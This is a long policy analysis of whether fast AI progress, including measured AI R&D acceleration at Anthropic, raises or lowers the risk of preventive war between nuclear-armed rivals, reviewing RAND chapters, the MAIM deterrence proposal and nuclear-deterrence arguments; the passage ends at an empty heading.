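A leap within months would be more likely if AI sped up the research that produces better AI. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one.

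According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

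Doubling the pace of AI progress implies a far larger change in how quickly researchers work. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If each normally contributes half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the output with the same computing power takes nine times as much work. Cotra estimates that the work increased four to nine times at the start of the speed-up and perhaps ten times now. Anthropic's staff informally put the increase at about twelve times.

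If better models keep raising that multiple, progress could keep accelerating, and Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The argument depends on whether AI's help grows faster than research gets harder. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the current pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

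Google's evidence is more mixed. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up of the lab's AI research as a whole. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times at the end of November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models. Both statements could be true, because the later one covers newer models and "a major factor" isn't a measurement, but they leave outsiders unsure how fast one of the world's leading labs is advancing.

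Models could therefore plausibly become much more capable within a few months, though nobody has yet shown that the acceleration in AI progress causes further acceleration.

### Why a lead in models is not yet a lead in military strength

A better AI model doesn't change a country's chance of winning a war until someone puts it to military use. Even if a model designed a better missile in an afternoon, engineers would still have to test it, factories would have to mass-produce it, and soldiers would have to learn to use it.

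Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, made a similar point in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a study for OpenAI based on interviews with senior national security figures. He compared an army that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

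Pruet and colleagues use an example to show how long even a dramatic change might take. Suppose that from 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and the submarines that many countries rely on for nuclear deterrence may no longer be able to hide. This enormous shift in power would still take ten years. A country six months ahead would have five extra years' worth of research but would still have to build the sensors and place them across the oceans.

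Computing power also limits how much a country can do with a good model. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that the Horinger site, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 therefore has about 14 times the capacity. If researchers and computing power matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, a project with 14 times the computing power and the same staff would make discoveries about 3.7 times as fast. If AI also did the researchers' work, extra computing power would supply extra labour too, and the project's speed advantage would approach 14 times.

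Comparing one pair of sites doesn't show the overall gap between the two countries, or how much of its capacity either government could use in an emergency. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking how long a country would need to redirect its computing power to a national purpose. A lasting gap would give the leader less reason to attack before its rival caught up, but it would also give the rival less hope of catching up peacefully.

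Some military uses of AI need no factories, because they run on computers that already exist. An AI system could find a way into an enemy's networks, break a code or plan a campaign. Pruet and colleagues describe how an advantage in planning could appear suddenly. Some operations contain traps, which are moves that look good until one has thought far enough ahead. A slight improvement could let one side's systems plan past that point when the other side's can't, and that side could then set traps its enemy can't avoid.

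Code-breaking could shift the balance even more abruptly, because defenders need years to replace vulnerable systems even when a safer method exists. An intelligence service that learned to break a code could also read encrypted messages it had recorded long before. So the shifts most likely to happen within months are in software and intelligence, while those that depend on new weapons would probably give a rival years to respond.

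### What a rival can see from outside

A government can learn a good deal about a rival's AI without spies. Large data centres take up land and use huge amounts of electricity, and companies want customers to know how good their models are. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave detailed scores for Google's model while it was still available only to selected users.

These scores show progress in jumps, though. Google's Argon scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index. The company's previous model outside its cheaper Flash line, released more than seven months earlier, scored 30, and the best Flash model scored 41. An observer who followed only the main line would have seen a single 23-point jump, while Google's researchers presumably saw a series of smaller gains.

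Unreleased models are harder to track. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was a single jump, when the company introduced a model called Mythos, and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. An outside government that carefully tracked public releases could therefore have missed the acceleration.

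Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions make commercial sense and may also slow a hostile state's programme, but they leave foreign governments knowing that stronger evidence of acceleration exists without knowing what it is.

Even the headline estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research became public only after a delay. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that report put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated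 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published this assessment on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, which is long enough for task lengths to double if they double every 3.6 months. The same week, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its separate threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

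An AI system's discoveries are probably the easiest thing to hide. Pruet and colleagues warn that an advance made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible for an adversary to see. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography and reported them privately to the US government. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that the companies restricted access to the findings and that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

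Foreign governments now know that these weaknesses exist, but the companies have not published the details. A government that relies on encrypted communications can't easily tell whether the United States could exploit any of them. It is in much the same position as the declining state in the models of hidden build-ups.

AI could also make secrets harder to keep. Pruet and colleagues suggest that it may become good at inferring private decisions from public behaviour, or at rediscovering technical secrets. Outside researchers once independently discovered an encryption method that British intelligence had kept secret for years. A state could therefore become better at uncovering its rival's secrets while its own AI discoveries stayed hidden, and the two effects need not cancel out.

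### What experts and officials believe

A government could see evidence of a rival's progress without recognizing what it means. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that nobody knows how to define AGI, and that the move from AGI to superintelligence might happen before people recognized it. A government that plans to react when its rival reaches AGI would first have to decide whether that had happened.

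Specialists who follow the data every day also have trouble judging how fast AI is advancing. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated that a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast seemed much too low. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original forecast, but it comes from different tasks, so it doesn't show which judgment was better. Mowshowitz was surprised that the speed-up at Anthropic surprised so many people, including METR staff. One researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

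Senior officials are further from the data. The main theme of Pruet and colleagues' interviews was "deep technical uncertainty", and no interviewee felt able to predict how AI would affect international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Another expert thought that officials had enough information but didn't believe it deep down.

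Pruet and colleagues think it is unusual for experts to disagree, as they do about AI, over whether a technology will change the basic reasons for and against a first strike. Experts also disagree about lasers and hypersonic missiles, but not on that question. The researchers suggest that such great uncertainty may be causing "a period of false stability", in which governments put off costly preparations because the danger might not be real.

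That inaction could lower the risk of war for now, as in the models where the declining state doubts that a shift is possible, but it could end quickly. Pruet and colleagues expect a nation that is permanently behind in AI to wait if the benefits arrive gradually. They think it might attack if it expects the benefits to arrive abruptly and bring a decisive advantage. So before a shift, the pace the weaker side expects matters more than the actual pace.

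The interviews provide no evidence of what Chinese leaders expect. All 18 people thanked in the study for interviews held posts at American institutions. OpenAI also has an interest in officials taking AI seriously. Chinese officials may be just as divided, or they may have agreed on a view that outsiders can't see.

### How late a rival would recognize, decide and act

The delay before recognition would depend on what changed. The delays in the table are judgments based on the cases above, except for the four months at Anthropic.

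| Sign of a shift | Who would know first | When a rival would probably learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| A very large new data centre | The builders and their suppliers | During construction |
| The abilities of a released model | Outside testers and early users | Within days |
| A speed-up of research inside a company | Its staff and a few evaluators | After several months (about four for Anthropic) |
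| A new way to break codes | The company, then its own government | Possibly never in detail |
| A new military use of AI | The armed forces that adopt it | Possibly only when they use it |

Spies or leaks could shorten any of these delays. The four-month delay at Anthropic also depended on the company letting evaluators in and allowing them to publish their main conclusions, neither of which a secret government project would do.

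If a software-based shift takes six months and a rival recognizes it after four, the rival has two months to decide and act. Israel needed six months in 2007 to act against a single building, and officials who disagree as widely as those in the OpenAI study would probably spend much of the time arguing about whether the shift was real. A rival without a plan would be too late. If the advantage depended on weapons that took another two years to build, the rival would have 26 months, and speed would give the leader little protection.

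Preparation could shorten both remaining steps. A government could decide in advance what evidence would justify an attack, and some analysts already propose deterring AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. A government could start preparing without secret information, because METR's conclusions, Anthropic's filings and forecasts of superintelligence within a year are all public. Since the details are secret, a rival that takes these public warnings seriously has reason to fear a sudden shift long before it could confirm one.

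## Expert analyses of speed and war risk in an AI race

Most writers on war and the AI race treat speed as a danger. The fullest published case for the opposite view is *Racing Toward Clarity*, a chapter by the political scientist Sarah Kreps in RAND's 2025 collection on the AGI race. Her argument differs from the one that rivals would have too little time to react, because she wants them to see the shift coming.

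### A shorter period of ambiguity

Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got or what would provoke them. Rival governments in that position tend to assume the worst and arm themselves, and both may come to feel that striking early is safer than waiting. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to monitor than missiles because much of the progress is in code, data and private computing clusters. The longer the ambiguity lasts, the more chances there are for a disastrous misjudgment.

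She also expects AGI to make crises safer once it exists. Governments could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and if several governments tested their plans on compatible systems, their expectations might converge. Her argument depends on some such improvement, because getting through a dangerous period quickly lowers the total risk only if the period after it is safer. She concedes that governments might trust these systems too much, and that small errors could build up over several steps of a decision.

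Kreps states two assumptions. The first is that AI progress is moderately transparent, so outsiders can follow it through published test results, disclosures about models and the size of computing facilities, even if the designs stay secret. The second is that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, although systems with some of its properties may come sooner.

Counted from 2025, the dates for full AGI fall between 2040 and 2055. They already look doubtful, because the length of task that leading models can handle now doubles every few months, and Anthropic expects AI to speed up its progress dramatically. An earlier arrival weakens her argument because it leaves less waiting time to cut. Suppose the ambiguous period carries a 1 percent risk of war each year. Shortening the period from 30 years to 15 lowers the total risk from 26 percent to 14. If AGI is only three years away, halving the wait lowers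 the total from about 3 percent to 1.5. Rushing would then do more harm than good if it added more than 1.5 percentage points of risk in some other way.

The assumption about transparency has held up somewhat better, since released models and large data centres are easy to observe. But research inside companies is not, as the late and heavily redacted account of Anthropic's progress showed. Kreps foresaw part of this problem, accepting that a state may put itself at a disadvantage by opening up when its rival doesn't, and that China might prefer secrecy in the hope of an early lead.

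The argument about reaction time needs the opposite conditions, since a rival runs out of time to attack only if it is late to notice the shift or to believe in it. The published test results that would calm a rival in Kreps's account would also give it more time to prepare an attack. A state therefore can't count on both effects, because racing in secret to keep surprise creates the ambiguity that Kreps fears.

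Openness also reduces only one of the causes of war in Fearon's theory, misjudgment. It doesn't solve the commitment problem, which sharply increased conflict in Quek's experiments. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the same difficulty. He thinks shared knowledge of AI capabilities probably lowers the risk of war, but warns that a country may become more worried as it learns more about its rival's AI.

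Kreps treats AGI as infrastructure for prediction and planning that several states could build and use, not as a secret weapon for the first state to build it. If she is right, there may be no great shift in power for rivals to prevent, and its fast arrival would be fairly harmless. If AGI did give one state an enormous lead, her argument wouldn't show that reaching it sooner was safer.

### Too little time for safeguards

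Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same RAND collection that the pace of competition is itself the danger. He expects that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. The editors present his view of speed and Kreps's as opposed, though his chapter doesn't answer Kreps directly.

Part of Brundage's case is that competition encourages carelessness. Companies used to hold some finished models back for many months, but by 2025 they were reporting outside testing periods of days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage expects governments to be tempted to do the same as they adopt AI for national security.

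Two of the crises he describes are wars. A "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, would begin when automated systems on both sides reacted to each other and did serious damage before any human understood what was happening. He calls the other a preemptive war, though it fits the usual definition of a preventive one. A state that believes its rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent, for example, may feel it has to strike first, even on incomplete information.

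Brundage thinks the Cold War is a poor guide to an AI race because the superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, establish military contacts, and agree on ways to build confidence. They set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them. With AI, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, leaving no time for that kind of learning.

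Brundage assumes that a government short of time would be more likely to act than to freeze. The evidence is mixed. Some participants in RAND's exercises wanted to bypass normal procedures, whereas France did almost nothing in the summer of 1866. But France had few troops ready, so a government with an attack already prepared might be more likely to act.

The risk of a flash war depends on how fast weapons react once a crisis has started, not on how fast power shifts, so even a 20-year shift could end in one. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist with a chapter in the same volume, presumes that wars don't start by accident and thinks the historical evidence for this is strong. That evidence comes from a time when people made the decisions, so it may be of little use for judging automated systems.

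Brundage thinks the leading companies are far from able to stop skilled foreign spies from stealing their models. If he is right, a preventive attack looks less likely, because a rival would never be far behind in software, although it might lack the computing power to use what it stole. Better security would let the leader pull further ahead without its rivals seeing it.

### Attacks to prevent a monopoly and attacks to keep one

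Burdette and Demelash ask more narrowly whether the race for AGI could tempt states into preventive war. They consider what would follow politically if rapid progress continued, and leave the technical forecasts to others. They draw on the research behind the bargaining models, including work by Fearon, Debs and Monteiro, and Bas and Coe.

Their answer depends on four variables, which Import AI quotes:

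- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how effective the various preventive strategies would be
- what those strategies would cost
- how inevitable leaders think a conflict with the rival is, where "conflict" includes extreme demands the rival might make once it is stronger

Greater speed affects at least two of these variables. It makes the expected shift more frightening, because a state that falls behind has less hope of catching up. It may also make an attack less effective, because it could come too late, and the claim about reaction time depends on this second effect. In Import AI's summary, the first effect outweighs the second. The risk of preventive attack falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, and rises if AI can improve itself and change the military balance very quickly. This conclusion holds for a government that expects the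 change early enough to strike before it begins.

Burdette and Demelash also describe two beliefs that could push leaders into such a gamble. Leaders would have to think that AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them, and that force could prevent this without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway. The second belief is hard to hold when the rival has nuclear weapons, which is a good reason to think that attacks would be rare even among frightened governments.

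Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios of how pressure for preventive action might lead to war and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find war more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of their paper, keeps both findings but applies the comparison to preventive attacks in general, which could include strikes that stop short of war.

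The comparison fits Schub's finding that declining states were more likely to attack when they started with a larger advantage. A state without AGI would have to attack based on a forecast, and its rival might be equally strong. A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and would expect to lose less in a fight.

This is a problem for the claim about reaction time, which covers only attacks by the state that is falling behind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slow shift carries a 2 percent risk of such an attack and a 30 percent chance of producing a monopoly, and that a monopolist attacks to keep its lead in 4 percent of cases. The total risk is about 3.2 percent. If a faster shift halves the first risk but doubles the chance of a monopoly, the total rises to about 3.4 percent. Speed would help more if it put the leader so far ahead that it no longer feared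 rivals catching up.

### What leaders believe about the pace

Mueller expects AGI no earlier than the 2030s and thinks major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb it. But he argues that the actual pace matters less for stability than what leaders believe about it. A government might attack to stop a rapid shift that would not have happened, or ignore one already under way.

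He argues that the race would cause a war only if AI gave leaders a new reason to use force and they then decided that an attack was worth its risks. He thinks Chinese leaders might not see such a reason. They could let the Americans pay to develop the technology, steal the results, and expect to use them better. They might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI. In either case, China would not attack even though it saw a fast shift clearly, so peace would not depend on catching it unprepared.

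RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of another study by Mueller, on possible responses to a rival's lead, suggests that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and date they don't know. In the models of hidden build-ups, the declining state may also either take preventive action or hold back, depending on how suspicious it is.

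If leaders are more likely to attack when they believe in powerful AI, it may be unwise for government advisers to convince them. Import AI calls this a trap and says that the obvious answer, that officials ought to know, is open to challenge. But keeping officials uninformed is hardly practical any more, because AI companies advertise their progress to customers and investors.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

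Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to rely on their ability to react in time. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they describe a system of deterrence modelled on mutual assured destruction, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Rival states watch one another's AI projects. If one of them makes a bid for dominance, the others sabotage it, perhaps first by secretly corrupting a model's training and in the extreme by destroying data centres. Because every state expects this, none makes the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers and that governments should make it more stable.

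A small calculation shows how much this asks of the saboteurs. Let m be the chance that rivals detect a bid for dominance and stop it in time, G what the racing state gains if it succeeds, and L what it loses if they stop it. Racing pays whenever

$$(1-m)\,G > m\,L.$$

To make racing unattractive, rivals have to stop more than half of all attempts if the gain from success equals the loss from being stopped, and more than nine in ten if the gain is nine times the loss. Sabotage must therefore be more certain to work when the prize is larger, and a faster project gives the saboteurs less time.

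MAIM and the claim about reaction time therefore depend on the same mechanism. Governments should never begin a project that rivals have time to stop, but one that moves too fast for that should succeed without being attacked. The most dangerous case is when a government thinks its project is too fast to stop and a rival thinks it can still stop it. Benson and Smith's model of alliances has a similar danger zone, where power shifts slightly too fast for concessions to work.

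Writing for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) answered the proposal within weeks in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They doubted that either country could hit enough targets, or hit them soon enough, and argued that a government would have no obvious threshold for deciding when to attack. They also doubted that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. In their view, each side would study the other with near paranoia, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr returned to these objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

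Mazarr adds that MAIM would work in the opposite way to nuclear deterrence. Deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM would make the threat of a first strike permanent.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (AI Frontiers) that the critics mistake self-defence for aggression, because the attempt to dominate everyone else is the coercive act. They also point out that military cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. They add that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to the importance of AI as American ones.

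The reply makes low-level sabotage more believable, but it doesn't remove the risk of a false alarm, in which a government sincerely defends itself against a project that was never a bid for dominance. The critics' two objections are also hard to reconcile. If neither side can do much damage, MAIM won't deter anyone, but it also shouldn't make both sides quick to attack. Both objections can hold only if leaders overestimate what sabotage can achieve, which is possible because they would be planning attacks that nobody has tried.

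### How likely is China to respond?

Delaney's paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the MAIM argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each, given that the earlier ones hold. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and that China would be the attacker.

| Claim | Delaney's probability | Chance that this claim and those above it all hold |
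|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| China then attacks, delaying American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% | 25% |

By subtraction, these figures also imply a 17 percent chance that China seriously disrupts American AI and the United States refuses to give way. This is not the same as a 17 percent chance of war, because a long campaign of cyberattacks could meet Delaney's definition of serious disruption without anyone firing a shot. He lists possible attacks in order of severity, from cyberattacks and deniable sabotage through assassinations and missile strikes to nuclear explosions high above the country, and thinks the extreme ones are far less likely.

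The numbers are Delaney's judgments after weighing published arguments, not results from a model or a set of past cases. Modest changes to them also change the product substantially. Giving the three claims chances of 50, 40 and 40 percent would produce 8 percent instead of 25, while chances of 85, 80 and 80 percent would produce 54.

Delaney comes close to stating the claim about reaction time. He writes that if AI improves too quickly, China may be blindsided, and if it improves too slowly, the United States may not gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that would let it impose its will on every other state. A takeoff between these extremes, lasting months to years, probably gives China time to notice and respond. He thinks a sudden jump would be surprising because progress has been fairly steady.

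By his figures, if a faster takeoff halved the chance that China saw its loss of power coming, from 70 to 35 percent, the chance of serious attacks would fall from 42 to 21 percent. But the other probabilities might also change. If China did expect a takeoff within weeks, it might be more willing to attack than if it expected to have years to catch up.

Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr similarly reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think that applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. This is some evidence that China might be slow to recognize a sudden shift, but both accounts are second-hand, and Mazarr warns that a single clear threshold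 could change minds in China.

Views also differ on whether the fear would be justified. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney gives the only country with superintelligence a better than even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had investigated the question replied that the chance was below 10 percent, mainly because nuclear retaliation is so hard to rule out, and expected other governments to be sceptical too. Delaney's main remedy for the remaining danger is a credible promise, made for example by building the AI to refuse to help its own government disempower other countries. Rivals would need a way to check this, and a very fast race would leave little time to develop one.

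### Agreements that have no time to form

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, starts from the possibility that AI will automate scientific research and make military technology change much faster. He distinguishes two ways this could lead to all-out war. Under "fundamental instability", there is no longer a peaceful arrangement that every side would want to keep. Under "failure to navigate", such an arrangement exists, but leaders don't find it.

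Cotton-Barratt argues that speed makes both more likely. States keep many promises today because they expect to deal with one another again and to be punished if they break their word. A state that raced far enough ahead could stop worrying about punishment, so its rivals would have no reason to trust it. He also expects secrets to become more numerous and more valuable when technology changes quickly. Leaders would have to judge weapons that nobody understood a year earlier, possibly under great stress. Even if a fair division of the benefits were available, they might run out of time to find it, or hold out too long for better terms.

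The last of these dangers can persist after the shift, because a sudden leap would leave the two sides negotiating new terms when they least understood the balance of power between them.

Cotton-Barratt briefly grants that in some scenarios things turn out better because people don't understand the situation and are blindsided. He still rejects deliberate concealment, because he thinks it would work only in particular circumstances and he would rather give decision-makers good analysis early. This is a fair objection to relying on speed, because the leader would have to be sure that its rival had noticed nothing, and a mistake could lead to nuclear war.

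He thinks a persistent slowdown would reduce the danger, although he finds it hard to name an action that would cause one. A temporary pause could increase the danger, because progress might be more explosive afterwards, particularly if some states had continued in secret. A badly designed pause could therefore turn a gradual shift in power into a sudden one. He thinks a well-timed pause could still help if governments used it to reach a common understanding of their situation.

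The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also wants a slowdown. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he counts a third world war among the dangers of racing to superintelligence and proposes a verified agreement in which the United States and China would slow down and be radically open about their work. He and Kreps both want governments to see what their rivals are doing but disagree about the pace. Her best arguments are for openness, which a slow race could also have.

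### Preparing for any pace

Mazarr thinks MAIM is designed for a sudden leap that is unlikely to happen. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, over a longer period than some advocates suggest, and at different times in different fields. In that case, no single moment would give one country the chance to dominate the rest. His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, includes formal promises by countries not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence gathering, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. Its most important part is protection against attacks and other harm from AI.

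His argument is probably stronger for military strength than for the models, because armed forces need years to turn discoveries into weapons. But "a thousand small steps" is less reassuring than it sounds, because the doubling time has been getting shorter and small steps can still follow one another very quickly.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, published by RAND in April 2026, is meant to help the United States avoid disaster however fast AI develops and whatever course it takes. They propose making the US AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. They took the idea from the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

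In Burdette and Demelash's terms, resilience of this kind would help in two ways. Dispersed and hardened data centres would make a preventive attack less effective. Defences against a rival's AI weapons would reduce the expected loss of power, and with it the reason to attack. Both effects would hold whether the shift was fast or slow, if the defences were ready in time.

Building data centres that a rival can't destroy could be risky, however, because they would also let their owner race without fear of sabotage. A rival that saw them going up might attack while it still could, much as Israel bombed the Osirak reactor before Iraq loaded its fuel. Delaney points out that people who favour MAIM should want the opposite policy, with data centres in remote places where sabotage would kill few people, and security loose enough for rivals to see what is going on.

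### Different meanings of "fast", and few numbers

These writers disagree about speed partly because they have different kinds of speed in mind.

| Source | What "fast" means | Likely effect on the risk of war | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreps | AGI arrives after a shorter period of ambiguity | Lower | Rivals can follow the progress |
| Brundage | The strategic situation changes within weeks or months | Higher | Governments don't agree on safeguards first |
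| Burdette and Demelash | AI quickly changes the military balance | Higher | Leaders expect a decisive and lasting advantage |
| Mueller | Whatever pace leaders expect | Either way | Beliefs matter more than the true pace |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A project finishes before rivals can sabotage it | Deterrence fails, with or without a war | Whether rivals still try to stop it |
| Mazarr | Superintelligence arrives at a single threshold | Higher | Leaders recognize the threshold |
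| Delaney | A takeoff shorter than months to years | Possibly lower | China does not see it coming |
| Cotton-Barratt | Automated research speeds up all technology | Higher | Leaders can't find or trust new agreements |
| Frelinger and Mueller | Any pace | Lower if states are resilient | Defences are ready in time |

The majority against speed is weaker evidence than it appears in the table, because the judgments aren't fully independent. Mueller contributed to four of the works discussed here and Mazarr to two, and RAND published or hosted most of them. The works also rely heavily on the same theory and the same few nuclear cases.

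Very few of these analyses attach numbers to the risk of war. The explicit probabilities come from Delaney and rest on personal judgment. Burdette and Demelash call the probability of war low, based on their framework and scenarios, but give no figure in their summary of the findings. A reader could take "low" to mean 1 percent or 10 percent, a difference that would matter a great deal for a war between nuclear powers.

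Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident in any particular estimate, but he argues that complete uncertainty about whether AI will make nuclear war more or less likely still raises the expected risk. If the present risk were 0.5 percent a year, and AI seemed equally likely to divide it by ten or multiply it by ten, the two possibilities would be 0.05 percent and 5 percent. Their average is about 2.5 percent, five times the present risk.

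Delaney's figures don't distinguish between a three-month takeoff and a three-year one, although he thinks the difference matters. A forecast that did would need separate estimates for each length, and for whether or not China expected the takeoff. It would also need to cover the years after the takeoff, when an attack by the leader becomes possible.

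## Whether an AI lead could be decisive against a nuclear-armed rival

An AI lead could be decisive against a nuclear-armed rival only if it took away the rival's ability to retaliate, because a state certain to lose a war may still be able to destroy its enemy's cities.

In Patell and Guest's definition, a decisive strategic advantage must also last indefinitely. They add that the leading state would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it could accept.

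### Why a disarming strike and a perfect defence are so hard

James Fearon, whose 1995 article supplied the bargaining model, doubts that any form of AI could be decisive against a nuclear-armed rival. He makes the case in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter in RAND's 2025 collection on the AGI race.

Fearon argues that a state once had to defeat an army before it could threaten the people behind it, but nuclear missiles can reach cities directly. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. Faster growth or better drones would therefore help a state much less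 against a nuclear-armed rival.

To be decisive against a nuclear-armed rival, AGI would have to let its owner either destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them or stop nearly all of them after launch.

A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, missile trucks, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and programs would have to work together on the first attempt, because nobody can rehearse the attack on the real target. Fearon can't see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success without such a rehearsal.

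The defender can also make the task harder without having AGI. It can build decoys, hide weapons on the seabed or move submarines into a large inland lake. It can choose between plans by tossing a coin, whose result no computer can predict without detailed information about the toss. To guard against cyberattacks, it can cut its launch systems off from outside networks and protect its orders with printed tables of random codes. A successful cyberattack would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the defender's government.

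Fearon thinks missile defence is even harder, because an attacker can add decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop a state from smuggling small nuclear devices into its enemy's country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is also developing a nuclear-armed torpedo, called Poseidon, that would bypass missile defences.

Fearon concedes that AI able to control people's minds would defeat all these precautions, but he thinks nuclear weapons might then be among the lesser worries.

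Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear deterrence at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reach a similar conclusion in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Radar is of little use underwater, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. They think AI could help an attacker more against missile trucks by narrowing the search area, but fake trucks and netting over roads would widen it again. Killing a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter that may contain the prime minister's orders to fire back.

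### How many warheads would survive

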